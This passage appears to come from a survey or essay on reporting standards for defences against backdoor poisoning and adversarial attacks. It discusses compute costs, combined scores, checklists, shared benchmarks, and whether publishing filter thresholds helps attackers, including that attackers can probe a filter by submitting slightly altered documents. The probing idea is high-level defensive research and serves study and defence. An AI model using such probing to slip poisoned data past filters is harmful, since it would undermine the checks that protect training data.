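The comparison of 15 defences by Abad and colleagues, including preparation and failed runs, used up the annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. If every paper had to run a comparison this large, only well-funded groups could publish.

But most of the rules on cost require much less, and timing a defence takes almost no extra work. A never-poisoned control means training one extra model for each poisoned one, and TARE-Z can need fewer, because one clean model can serve as the control for several attacks that share a training recipe. Xu and colleagues needed 118 GPU-hours, about five days on a single GPU, to fill a table of seven attacks and eight defences. Kumar and Sahaym, one of whom is based at a high school, ran their main experiments in 35.8 hours of processor time without a GPU.

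Comparing defences takes a lot of work when it involves large datasets, many rival defences and repeated runs. Abad and colleagues suggest a public list of verified baseline results, so that each team needs to run only its own method. Pan and Yao have published code and results of this kind for fast adversarial training. A new team can reuse accuracy figures from such a list if it follows the same procedure, but it can't reuse times measured on another machine. It could rerun one or two of the listed methods to see how its own hardware compares.

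Reviewers could also ask for fewer experiments when a team has little computing power. A paper with one dataset, honest timings and a clear statement of what it did not test is more useful than one with five datasets and no timings.

### Single scores

People want a single score so that they can rank defences, but a combined score can hide a serious weakness or reward the wrong thing. The rating in BackdoorBench counts any gain in clean accuracy as no change, which helped to hide the effect of its faulty schedules. Bunzel reports clean and robust accuracy separately because any formula that combined them would hide information.

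Reporting the figures separately makes this kind of gaming harder but does not prevent it. A filter can still achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking most legitimate documents, though Kumar and Sahaym do not consider such a filter a detector. Comparing filters at the same false positive rate removes the advantage of doing this.

Operators have to combine the figures to make a decision. They should use their own estimates of attack rates and losses, because these differ too much between a bank and a photo-sharing site for a single public score to suit both.

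### Does disclosure help attackers?

A detailed report might help an attacker. For example, if a filter's threshold is public, an attacker who can compute the filter's scores knows how suspicious a document can look before the filter blocks it. The economic study by Merkle and colleagues concluded that a rational defender would hide as much as possible.

Carlini and colleagues accept a replaceable secret only if attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Their example is a defence that adds the same secret numbers to every output. An attacker who knows the original output can subtract it from the altered one to recover the secret.

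A filter's threshold is easy to replace but may fail this test, because an attacker can submit slightly different documents and see which get through. Kumar and Sahaym released code that does this, arguing that the attackers they assume could already do it.

Most cost figures reveal much less. An attacker who knows that a filter takes 12 milliseconds or removes 2.6% of clean documents still does not know what to write to get past it. An operator who wants to keep the threshold private can still publish the false positive rate it produces. The case for keeping costs secret is therefore weak, even if it is stronger for some details of the defence.

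### Boxes ticked without care

The first item on the 2019 checklist is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues point out that a useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, does not satisfy them all. Similarly, most inventors of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke could have reported that they had tested against adaptive attacks.

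Rules that require a number are harder to satisfy with a vague statement such as "We considered efficiency". They call for a specific claim, such as "11.9 ms per query on this processor", that someone else can check.

Reported numbers can still be wrong. In an early draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported that a rival filter, DRS, blocked most legitimate documents, although its target was to block only 1% of them. They had calibrated it on 199 documents, too few for a method that had to estimate patterns across 384 dimensions. With the sample size that the inventors of DRS specify, it blocked about 10%. Published code and settings give other researchers a chance to find such errors, so the cost table should come with both.

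### Have earlier checklists changed practice?

The best evidence that reporting rules help is the rapid spread of adaptive attacks in defence papers between 2017 and 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to community efforts and guidelines. They also see progress in code sharing, since the inventors of all thirteen defences they examined had released their code or provided it on request.

The 2019 checklist can't explain all of the increase, which began before it was published. The paper that broke the ICLR 2018 defences had already shown researchers what could happen if they skipped these tests. Fear of a public failure may have persuaded more researchers to run them than the checklist did. Researchers don't face similar embarrassment for leaving out running times, so rules about reporting cost may spread more slowly.

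The norm has also spread unevenly, since many backdoor papers still do not test against an adaptive attacker. The checklist was written for adversarial examples, so researchers in neighbouring areas may not have thought it applied to them. The proposals from 2025 and 2026 are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect, although at least one team, Xu and colleagues, has built on an earlier recommendation with its twin.

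Conferences could require the table with each submission, and reviewers could check it for blanks in a minute or two. Building the measurements into shared software might work better, because authors would get the figures without extra effort. AttackBench already counts every forward and backward pass automatically. BackdoorBench could time each repair. It could also run each repair on a clean model by default, once its developers allowed a poisoning rate of zero.

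Shared software can also spread mistakes to everyone who uses it, as happened with BackdoorBench's training schedules and the weak version of APGD. People who did not write the software would still need to check the figures it generates automatically from time to time.
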